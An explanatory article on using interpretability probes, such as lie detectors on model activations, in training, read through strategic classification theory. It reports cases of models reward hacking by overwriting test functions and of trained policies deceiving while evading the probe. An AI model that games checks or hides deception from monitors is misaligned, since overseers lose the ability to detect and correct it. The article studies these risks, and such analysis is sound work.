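# What strategic classification theory predicts when interpretability probes enter training

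## What is a probe, and how does it enter training?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and uses the result to pick the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and estimates whether the text has some property, such as whether the model is lying. Developers mostly use probes to monitor a model while it runs, but some researchers now also use a probe's output in training. They hope this will make the model more honest, but the model may learn to avoid detection by the probe without becoming more honest.

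### Reading a property from activations

Linear probes began as a research tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network to measure how well its activations separated the classes. They compared the probes to thermometers and made sure that the probes did not affect the network.

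The best-studied form today, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it, is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. Write *h* for those activations. The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a list *w*, and a constant *c*. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

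score = σ(*w*·*h* + *c*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

To fit the weights, a researcher runs responses labelled honest or deceptive through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts *w* and *c* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the language model. The researcher also chooses which layer and tokens to read. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used the middle layer and the last token of the response. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used layer 20 of 34 and averaged the activations over all the generated tokens.

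Probes need little extra compute because they read activations the model already produces. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that matched the accuracy of monitors made from full language models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google now runs such probes in its Gemini models to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks.

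Somebody has to set a threshold, and the probe flags any response that scores above it. Suppose a probe has scored 100 lies and 100 truthful answers, and its owner is considering two thresholds.

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 60% | 1% |

The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of lies that the probe flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful answers that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both. In practice most answers are truthful, so false alarms can outnumber the lies caught. If 100 answers in 10,000 are lies, the threshold of 0.5 flags 90 lies and 990 truthful answers. Owners therefore tend to choose high thresholds and accept that more lies get through. The TPR of Cundy and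 Gleave's detector rose from about 35% to 99.8% as they let the FPR rise from 0 to 25%.

The AUC (area under the curve, or AUROC) measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random truth, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 200 answers in the example form 10,000 pairs of one lie and one truth. The two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. The lie falls in a higher band than the truth in 8,640 pairs, and both fall in the same band in another 1,230. Counting half of those ties as wins for the lie gives an AUC of about 0.93. This is a good score, but the same probe misses 40 lies in 100 at the stricter threshold. For training, these misses matter at least as much as the AUC, because the training process treats each missed lie as acceptable.

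Real probes often do better than this. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that a logistic-regression probe for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, had an AUC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which use many layers and tokens at once, on about 163,000 labelled transcripts. In one set of simulated tasks, their strongest probe detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that used only the text of the agents' actions. They also prepared two models that deny the same hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe distinguished the two denials with an AUC of 0.995, which no reader could do from the text. Detecting such differences is the main reason to use activations.

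These figures apply to the data and model used to measure them. A probe picks up whatever separates the labelled examples, which may include features that only accompany lying. Cundy and Gleave, for example, noticed that their detector relied in part on the syntax of the response. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted to short inputs did poorly on long ones. Training changes the model's responses and can also change its activations, so a high AUC before training does not guarantee a high AUC afterwards.

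### How developers train a model's behaviour

A new language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then put it through post-training, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how post-training has grown from three steps into many rounds that mix several methods. The model being post-trained is called the policy, because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

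Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples but gets no signal about other responses, including which ones to avoid.

Preference optimization trains a policy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Researchers call this training off-policy because the responses come from a fixed collection and the policy generates none during training. The policy is therefore unlikely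 to discover a trick that appears nowhere in the collection.

On-policy reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own responses, which are scored during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the first three each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the last gets about −1.73. If all four receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The policy can produce a new kind of response by chance, and if that response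 receives a high reward, training makes it common.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a brake, the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Training then maximizes

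average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the brake. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO: it takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by e^(reward/β), up to a scaling factor. Small changes in β can therefore matter a great deal. Say the reference model makes response A a hundred times likelier than response B, and B earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, the best policy still prefers A by about 37 to 1. With β = 0.1 it prefers B by about 220 to 1. Actual training may stop well short of that optimum.

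### Four places for a probe

A probe can help label the training data. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, a lie that the probe flags goes to a careful, expensive reviewer, while a cheap labeller who is easily fooled judges the rest. They simulated both labellers so that a flagged lie was preferred to the truthful answer in about 5% of comparisons, and an unflagged lie in about 73%. The probe isn't used after this step, even where reinforcement learning follows, because the later stages learn from the labels. Wehner and Fritz used their probe's scores to choose the labels directly. They had a small model write five replies to each hostile comment, marked the reply with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and ran DPO on the pairs.

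Screening is a lighter use of a probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward without doing the intended task. In one of their environments, a model could pass a programming exercise by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In the screening version, they dropped every response that the probe flagged. A dropped response does not update the policy, so the hack is neither rewarded nor penalized.

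The same researchers also used the probe to change the reward. One version subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold, set at a 5% false positive rate on validation data. Another subtracted a penalty proportional to the score, so even a small drop in the score reduced the penalty. In both versions, the probe affects the policy through a single reward for the whole response.

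Finally, the probe's score can be a term in the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Wehner and Fritz tried this with supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, using

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × probe score

with λ, the weight of the probe, at 1. They froze the probe and let gradients flow through it into the language model, which means that calculus supplies the direction in which each activation should move to lower the score. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, uses the phrase "interpretability-in-the-loop training" for any arrangement in which a reading of the model's internals feeds the reward or the loss.

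### What the probe's verdict rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came later. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to detectors of bad intentions in AI systems. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that training against such a detector partly favours better thoughts but is also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Others have turned this into a rule against the practice, which they call "the most forbidden technique".

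A GRPO example illustrates both halves of Yudkowsky's sentence. Suppose the policy produces four responses to one prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 if the probe passes it and 0 if the probe flags it. Three are lies, and the probe flags them all. The fourth passes and gets an advantage of +1.73, whether it is truthful or a lie that the probe missed. Reinforcing it makes the policy more honest in the first case and better at that kind of lie in the second. Which effect dominates depends on how often the policy produces each kind of response and how often the probe errs, and Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't specify either rate.

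Training against a probe can produce honest behaviour, which is the aim. It can also produce a policy that still misbehaves and is still flagged by the probe. Wong and colleagues saw this when their penalties were small or rare, and the policy learned the hack despite them. Goodhart's law gives reason to fear a third outcome, obfuscation, in which the unwanted behaviour persists but the detector's score for it falls. In some of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs, the trained policies deceived in more than 85% of their responses and evaded the detector.

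Open misbehaviour is a failure, but the model's owner knows about it. Honesty and obfuscation are harder to tell apart, because the probe flags fewer answers in both cases. The probe with the threshold of 0.9 flagged 61 of the 200 answers in the earlier example. If it flags 8 of 200 new answers after training, the policy may now lie only 10 times, with the probe still catching 60% of lies and falsely flagging 1% of truths. Or the policy may still lie 100 times, with the probe now catching only 7 lies and falsely flagging one truth. Telling which has happened requires a second source of evidence, such as a check of each answer against known facts.

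People who know how a bank or university will judge them face a similar choice, since they can either come to deserve a better score or obtain one without deserving it. Strategic classification theory predicts which they will choose from what each option requires of them and what they gain from it. The theory is about people, so applying it to a policy in training is an inference. But training also favours changes that raise the reward while adding little KL penalty, so the same conditions may determine whether the policy learns honesty or obfuscation.

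## What happens to a classifier when those it judges know the rule?

A classifier that works well on past data can fail once people know how it works. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) explain why with an example in *Strategic Classification*. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could favour applicants with the most books at home. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads. Researchers call it gaming when people change the measured features without changing the quality those features indicate.

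One common defence is to keep the rule secret, as credit-scoring companies do. Hardt and colleagues think this is fragile, because a formula can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. They ask instead how accurate a classifier can be when everyone it judges knows exactly how it works.

### The designer moves first

Their model is a game between Jury, who designs the classifier, and Contestant, who represents all the agents it will judge. Each agent starts with some features *x*, and a true rule *h* assigns the correct label to them, +1 for qualified and −1 for unqualified. The game has three steps.

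1. Jury publishes a classifier *f*.
2. Each agent sees *f* and may change its features from *x* to some other *y*, at a manipulation cost of *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The classifier gives its verdict on the new features.

An agent's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), the verdict minus the cost of moving from *x* to *y*. The *y* with the highest payoff is the agent's best response. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so an agent facing rejection moves to the lowest-cost features that *f* accepts if that cost is below 2. Agents stay where they are if they already pass or if the cost of moving is too high.

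Jury's payoff is the share of agents whose final verdict matches *h*(*x*), the correct verdict on their original features. In this model, buying books never makes a child a better pupil. Representing agents who respond to a test by actually improving requires a different model.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Going first helps Jury, who can work out how the agents would respond to every possible classifier and then publish the one that will be most accurate once they have responded. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy Jury can reach the strategic maximum. Ordinary machine learning instead assumes that future cases will look like past ones. Both sides gain when a good student gets into a good school, so the game isn't a pure contest.

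### When the best rule is easy to find

How hard it is to reach the strategic maximum depends on the costs. The easy case is one where every set of features has a price, and an agent who moves pays the difference. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. Their general definition allows one function for the starting point and another for the destination:

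*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

With separable costs, Jury needs only a threshold on price. Suppose Jury accepts some arbitrary collection of feature sets, and the lowest price among them is 10. Every rejected agent who decides to move can go to the feature set with that price, so whether an agent gets accepted depends only on whether reaching a price of 10 is worth the cost. Jury would get the same outcome by accepting everything with a price of 10 or more. The algorithm therefore only has to find one number, instead of searching all possible classifiers. Given a sample of agents with correct labels, it tries each relevant threshold, counts the mistakes that would remain after the agents had moved, and keeps the threshold with the fewest.

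Hardt and colleagues prove that this algorithm runs quickly and, with enough examples, gets as close as Jury likes to the strategic maximum. This holds even when the true rule *h* is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because the agents' movements wipe out the fine detail. But the strategic maximum may itself be low. If the features that are hard to acquire have little to do with quality, no threshold on that difficulty will pick out the qualified agents.

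Separability is also a strong assumption. As *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it implies that for any two sets of features, moving between them takes no effort in at least one direction. The assumption fails if an applicant with high marks and no hobbies and another with low marks and many hobbies would each have to work to look like the other.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. This remains true when Jury knows the correct label of every agent, and when the costs behave like ordinary distances, with the same cost in both directions and no savings from a detour. For a population of *N* agents, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an accuracy within 1/*N*^η of the best, for any constant η above zero. The problem is hard because each set of features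 Jury accepts draws in nearby agents, some qualified and some not, and these groups overlap. In the proof, agents gain 2 from being accepted, so they will make a move that costs 1.5 but not one that costs 2.5. Choosing which points to accept is then as hard as solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem.

This result concerns worst cases, and designers can still do well on real data. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers lose money by removing a link or a phone number but can add words almost for free. They deliberately gave the algorithm a different cost function from the one the simulated spammers faced. It still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when the spammers could change their reviews only a little. *Strategic Classification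 Made Practical* (2021) returns to the spam data with a method that handles a wider range of costs. In its tests, a classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate on unaltered reviews but only about 54% accurate once the spammers could respond, compared with 50% for guessing.

A designer who anticipates gaming has to know roughly what it costs those being judged. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm that is unsure of these costs because its current decisions will change them. For example, lax oversight can make gaming easier later.

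### A worked example

Suppose a college's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those whose natural score is 0.5 or more are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to everyone (simplified from the gain of 2 above), and raising a score costs 5 per unit. Nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2, because that would cost more than admission is worth.

If the college ignores gaming, it sets the threshold at 0.5. Every applicant between 0.3 and 0.5 then finds it worthwhile to move up to 0.5. The college admits them all, so 20% of its decisions are wrong.

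If the college anticipates gaming, it sets the threshold at 0.7. Applicants at 0.5 find it just worthwhile to raise their scores to 0.7, and those below 0.5 do not, so the college admits exactly the qualified applicants. Scores are still inflated, but everyone has the same ability to inflate them, so the college can correct for this by raising the threshold.

Now suppose that half the applicants pay only 2 per unit, perhaps because they can afford good tutors, and that being in this half is unrelated to being qualified. They can raise their scores by up to 0.5. The college would need a threshold of 1.0 to judge them correctly, but it still needs 0.7 for the others. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it has to use a single threshold for both. With 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, the mistakes are as follows.

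| Threshold | Unqualified, pay 2, admitted | Unqualified, pay 5, admitted | Qualified, pay 5, rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 100 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.85 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 15% |

No threshold gets the error below 15%. Raising the threshold anywhere between 0.7 and 1.0 excludes equal numbers of unqualified applicants with low gaming costs and qualified applicants with high ones. The college knows the costs and responds to them as well as it can, but a final score of 0.85 may now belong to a qualified applicant whose cost is 5 per unit or to an unqualified one whose cost is 2.

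Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove a general version of this. When one group can game the classifier more easily than another, every sensible threshold admits unqualified members of the low-cost group, rejects qualified members of the high-cost group, or does both. The accuracy that Hardt and colleagues guarantee for separable costs depends on everyone facing the same cost function. When scores are evenly spread and costs rise linearly, as here, all thresholds in the middle range are equally good. If the cost of each further step rises with the score, the best threshold is the one that suits the low-cost group, and if it falls, the best is the one that suits the high-cost group.

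### Why unequal ability does the damage

The college can solve its problem by making gaming cheaper. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 0.7 and then subsidizes tutoring so that everyone pays 2 per unit. It can now raise the threshold to 1.0 and make no mistakes. Almost every qualified applicant has to pay more than before, and no applicant is better off. Hu and colleagues found that subsidies in their model can also benefit the designer while making both groups worse off, including the group that receives the subsidy.

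Even when applicants are equally able to raise their scores, the college can separate them only if the scale extends far enough. If everyone paid only 1 per unit, the correct threshold would be 1.5, which is above the maximum score. Every applicant could afford to reach the maximum, so the college could not separate them.

The error rate also depends on which applicants can game the classifier more easily. Suppose each unit of change takes qualified applicants 2 units of effort and unqualified ones 5. A threshold of 0.8 then makes no mistakes, because every qualified applicant can reach it and no unqualified applicant can. This is the favourable case in Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s, in which employers can infer ability from education because able people find it easier to get. If the efforts are reversed, so that unqualified applicants need 2 and qualified ones 5, the lowest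 possible error doubles from 15% to 30%. Unequal ability to game the classifier is harmful when it is unrelated to quality, and in this example it is worse when the unqualified have the advantage.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the same problem in terms of two hidden traits. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability is how easily they can do more. An observer sees only what the person does, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the college example, raising the value of admission from 1 to 2 increases the lowest possible error from 15% to 25%. The paper also shows that letting more people see a measure can make it less useful to those who already relied on it. If landlords and employers start to check credit scores,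 borrowers have more reason to game their scores, and banks may learn less from them.

### Responding less than the data suggest

A college that admits or rejects applicants can only move its threshold, while a bank that sets interest rates can also choose how strongly to respond to a credit score. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works out how strong the response should be. In the model, each agent has a natural action *n* and a gaming ability *g*, and the designer sees a measure *x*. The designer's decision is *s* × *x* plus a constant, where *s* is the weight on the measure. The designer wants the decision to be as close as possible to *n*.

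Each extra unit of *x* gains the agent *s*. Raising *x* above *n* costs (*x* − *n*)² / (2*mg*), where *m* describes how easy the measure is to manipulate in general. The agent keeps going until the next small step would cost as much as it gains, which gives

*x* = *n* + *m* × *s* × *g*

If *g* is the same for everyone, all agents add the same amount, so the designer can subtract it and recover *n* exactly, however strong the incentive. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) finds the same in a model where the designer sees several features at once. If *g* varies, a high *x* may come from a high *n* or a high *g*, and a larger weight *s* makes the two harder to tell apart.

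Suppose *m* is 1, and *n* and *g* are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Before anyone games, *x* equals *n*, so a regression on past data gives a weight of 1. Once agents respond to that weight, half the variation in *x* comes from gaming ability, and a new regression gives 0.5. If the designer switches to 0.5, people game less, and the next regression gives 0.8. Repeating this leads to a fixed point at about 0.68, where the regression gives the weight already in use. This looks like the right answer because no analysis of the current data would give a reason to change it.

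Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer can do better with a lower weight, about 0.59 in this case. The table splits the average squared error into two parts. Information loss is the error that remains even with the best possible use of *x*, and misuse is the extra error from using a different weight.

| Weight *s* | Weight the data then suggest | Information loss | Misuse | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
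| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The designer would also get a total error of 1 by ignoring *x* and treating everyone as average, so the naive weight of 1 makes the measure worthless. There is no misuse at the fixed point, and lowering the weight slightly from there adds very little. It also weakens the incentive to game, which reduces information loss by much more. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 removes about 0.06 of information loss and adds about 0.03 of misuse.

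The lower weight is hard to stick to. When the weight is 0.59, people game less, the measure becomes more reliable and a fresh regression gives a weight of 0.74. If the designer switches to 0.74, people have more reason to game and the improvement disappears. The designer has to commit to a weight that will look too low afterwards. A single large firm such as Google may manage this, since it can choose to pay less attention to the parts of a web page that owners can easily manipulate. Frankel and Kartik doubt that a bank in a competitive market could, because it would lose out to rivals that made full use of the data.

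Ball proposes having an intermediary combine the features into a single score. A lender who sees only the score can't put more weight on individual features. The best score underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that it is still right on average. It reduces the weight more on features that some people can distort much more easily than other people can. For example, a borrower can lower the share of available credit in use by spreading purchases over several cards, while a long credit history is harder to fake.

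The advice to respond less is for designers who care only about the natural action. A college might also value the ability to prepare for a test, since that ability may help students later. If it values this enough, it should respond more strongly than at the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik also consider only rules that are straight lines, which makes the calculation manageable but excludes thresholds like the college's.

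### What honest agents pay

When raising a score cost every applicant 5 per unit, a threshold of 0.7 gave the college perfect accuracy. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changed which applicants inflated their scores, from unqualified ones between 0.3 and 0.5 to qualified ones between 0.5 and 0.7, who now had to do so to get in. The number of applicants gaming the rule and their total cost stayed the same.

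*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden, the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted. In the example, it is zero at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.2 at a threshold of 0.7, or a fifth of what admission is worth. The paper proves that whenever it costs more to reach features that signal better qualifications and nothing to reach features that signal worse ones, any classifier that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher social burden. Among the classifiers a sensible designer would choose, the most accurate imposes the highest burden.

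They argue that designers should often choose an intermediate threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would cut the college's error rate from 20% to 10% and impose a burden of only 0.05. Removing the remaining errors would add another 0.15 to the burden. An aid agency choosing whom to help after a disaster might well accept some errors, since the people who qualify are the ones least able to bear the burden.

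The burden also falls unevenly. If one group's cost is 2 per unit and another's is 5, a threshold of 0.7 imposes a burden of 0.08 on the first group and 0.2 on the second. At a threshold of 1.0, the burdens are 0.5 and 1.25, so many qualified people in the second group will give up because getting admitted would cost them more than it is worth. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender who raises the threshold to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, even if raising a score by a point costs everyone the same.

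All these results assume that agents find their best response, and real people may not. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) is one attempt to model them more realistically. Milli and colleagues expect people to get better at gaming a classifier as they learn how it works. For example, self-published romance authors used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers could start with the threshold they would use if no one gamed the classifier, then raise it gradually as people learn.

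### Two predictions for probes

The analogy with training remains an inference. In it, a policy's possible responses take the place of the agents, and the manipulation cost is the reward the policy loses, or the KL penalty it incurs, by changing a response to lower its probe score. If this cost is about the same for all responses, the theory predicts that training will shift their scores by similar amounts. The probe would catch fewer lies at its old threshold, but its AUC should hold up, and a new threshold should restore its true positive rate. If the manipulation cost is much lower for some lies than for others, and lower than for truthful answers, the theory predicts a loss of information. The AUC should then fall, no new threshold would fully repair the probe, and the damage should grow with the probe's weight in the reward.

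## When does being judged make agents improve rather than game the test?

The college in the earlier example could only sort its applicants, because nothing they did changed whether they were qualified. Real applicants can also study, and an exam gives them a reason to. Whether they study or cheat depends on how much effort each takes and what the exam rewards.

### Studying or cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat this as a choice about how to spend effort. An agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several activities, each of which raises one or more features. If *x*ⱼ is the effort spent on activity *j*, and *α*ⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature *i*, then

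feature *i* = *f*ᵢ(*α*₁ᵢ*x*₁ + *α*₂ᵢ*x*₂ + …)

where *f*ᵢ rises with effort but may level off. The evaluator sees the features and not the effort. It announces a rule that turns features into a score and never punishes a higher feature. The agent then divides its effort in whatever way gives the best score.

Their example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster than studying does. But matching an hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the fastest way to raise the final grade by giving enough weight to both scores. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the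 final grade.

| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating | Copying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Studying |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheating |

A student does best by studying as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. A student can get the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over, so no choice of weights will make this student study.

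The general condition compares the activity the evaluator wants with every possible substitute. Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ as the smallest total effort, on any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on the wanted activity. κ is never above 1, because the mix can simply be one unit of the wanted activity. If κ is below 1, as in the second class (2/3), the agent will put no effort into the wanted activity under any rule of this kind. If κ equals 1, some rule will make the agent put all its effort there. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum of the features is then enough, and give a fast algorithm for finding the weights.

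The evaluator has to know how much each activity contributes to each feature, and the agent has to know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption. It also considers agents who only want a good chance of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always want a higher score. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) lets agents move up and down levels over time, and finds that this can make improvement worthwhile in the long run, even when the easiest way to game takes no more effort than the easiest way to improve.

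### Causes and symptoms

A software company might favour job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Past data would show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions raises skill only in the first case.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this example to define the difference between improvement and gaming. If *Y* is the quality the evaluator cares about, the improvement that a rule *f* produces is

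*I*(*f*) = average *Y* after people respond to *f* − average *Y* before

They say that a rule incentivizes improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive and gaming otherwise.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose a method exists that, for any situation, either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that there is none. For two directly linked quantities, such as contributions and skill, we can use it to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. The method returns a rule if contributions affect skill, but reports that there is none if skill affects contributions, because changing contributions then does nothing for skill. The result shows which quantity causes the other, and repeating the test for every link in a network of variables gives all the directions.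 The proof assumes that whenever one quantity causes another, some change to the first would raise the second.

Observational data generally can't determine these causal directions, so a designer needs experiments or other outside knowledge. Miller and colleagues conclude that designers who skip the causal question are unlikely to succeed, but they don't take this difficulty as proof that the task is infeasible, since people do solve causal problems. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that much of the later work assumes the designer already knows which features lead to improvement, and that this knowledge is often unavailable.

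It would be natural to conclude that a rule should use only features that cause the quality. But a rule based on a symptom can also produce improvement. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises the score on a coding test, and the company looks only at the score. An applicant can increase practice by *p* and the test score by *t*, at a cost of

0.625*p*² + 0.625*t*² − 0.75*pt*

The last term lowers the cost of raising the score and practicing together. If each point on the test is worth 1 to the applicant, the best response is to raise the score by 1.25 and practice by 0.75, which makes the applicant more skilled. Without that term, the applicant would raise only the score. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a designer has to know people's costs as well as the causal structure.

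Similarly, training against a probe that detects a by-product of lying could still make a policy more honest if the easiest way to remove the by-product is to stop lying.

### What causal features guarantee

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask how well a classifier performs if it uses only causal features, which directly affect the outcome. Their model also includes spurious features, which don't affect the outcome but share a hidden cause with it. For a bank, income may be causal, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect an applicant's background. Each applicant will spend up to a fixed budget to turn a rejection into an approval.

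Suppose applicants repay if their income plus a hidden factor, which is either 0 or 4, is at least 10. Applicants with incomes between 6 and 10 are ambiguous, because the bank can't tell from income alone whether they will repay. If the bank requires an income of 10 and everyone can raise their income by 4, all the ambiguous applicants do so and then repay. Applicants who stay below 10 started below 6 and would have defaulted. The bank therefore makes no mistakes, and this remains true if applicants become willing to raise their incomes by more than 4. If they can raise their incomes by only 2, however, the bank wrongly rejects an applicant with an income of 7 and a hidden factor of 4.

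Góis and colleagues prove more generally that if applicants can always outweigh the hidden factor with a limited change to their causal features, some causal classifier makes no mistakes for any budget above a certain size. A classifier that also rewards education may lead applicants to spend their budget on certificates, which don't help them repay.

Their second result drops the assumption that applicants can outweigh the hidden factor. It uses cross-entropy loss, which charges a classifier more the less probability it gave to what actually happened. Once people have responded, the loss of a classifier trained on older data splits into three parts:

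loss = incomplete information + transfer error + remaining randomness

Incomplete information is the loss that results when the bank can't see the hidden factor. Transfer error arises when the best classifier for the old data is no longer best for the new data. Remaining randomness is the uncertainty that would persist even if the bank knew the causal features and the hidden factor.

A causal classifier that was optimal on the old data has no transfer error, because income affects repayment in the same way after people change their incomes. It loses whatever education would have revealed about the hidden factor, but this loss has a fixed limit. If the hidden factor takes two values, the loss is at most one bit per applicant. A classifier that uses every feature has more information, but its transfer error has no upper limit, since people can change the spurious features as much as they like.

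The theorem doesn't imply that the causal classifier is always better. If people hardly respond, it can do worse because it ignores education, which is still useful information. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier put less and less weight on the spurious feature as budgets grew, and eventually none.

The model also qualifies the earlier finding that designers who anticipate gaming burden the people they judge. A bank that anticipates gaming approves fewer applicants, and applicants are worse off in the short term. But if defaulting is costly enough for borrowers, they can gain in the long run, because some of them raise their incomes instead of gaming the rule.

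These results assume that the bank observes an applicant's actual income, so applicants can't get a loan with forged payslips. A probe's owner can't make the equivalent assumption, because the probe reads a pattern of numbers whose meaning may change during training.

### Comparing honesty, open misbehaviour and evasion

Applying these models to a policy in training is again an inference. The nearest precedent is *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model to AI systems. In that model, workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can easily measure. The paper concludes that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example suggests a weaker conclusion, because a teacher who sees only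 two scores can sometimes get a student with three options to do nothing but study.

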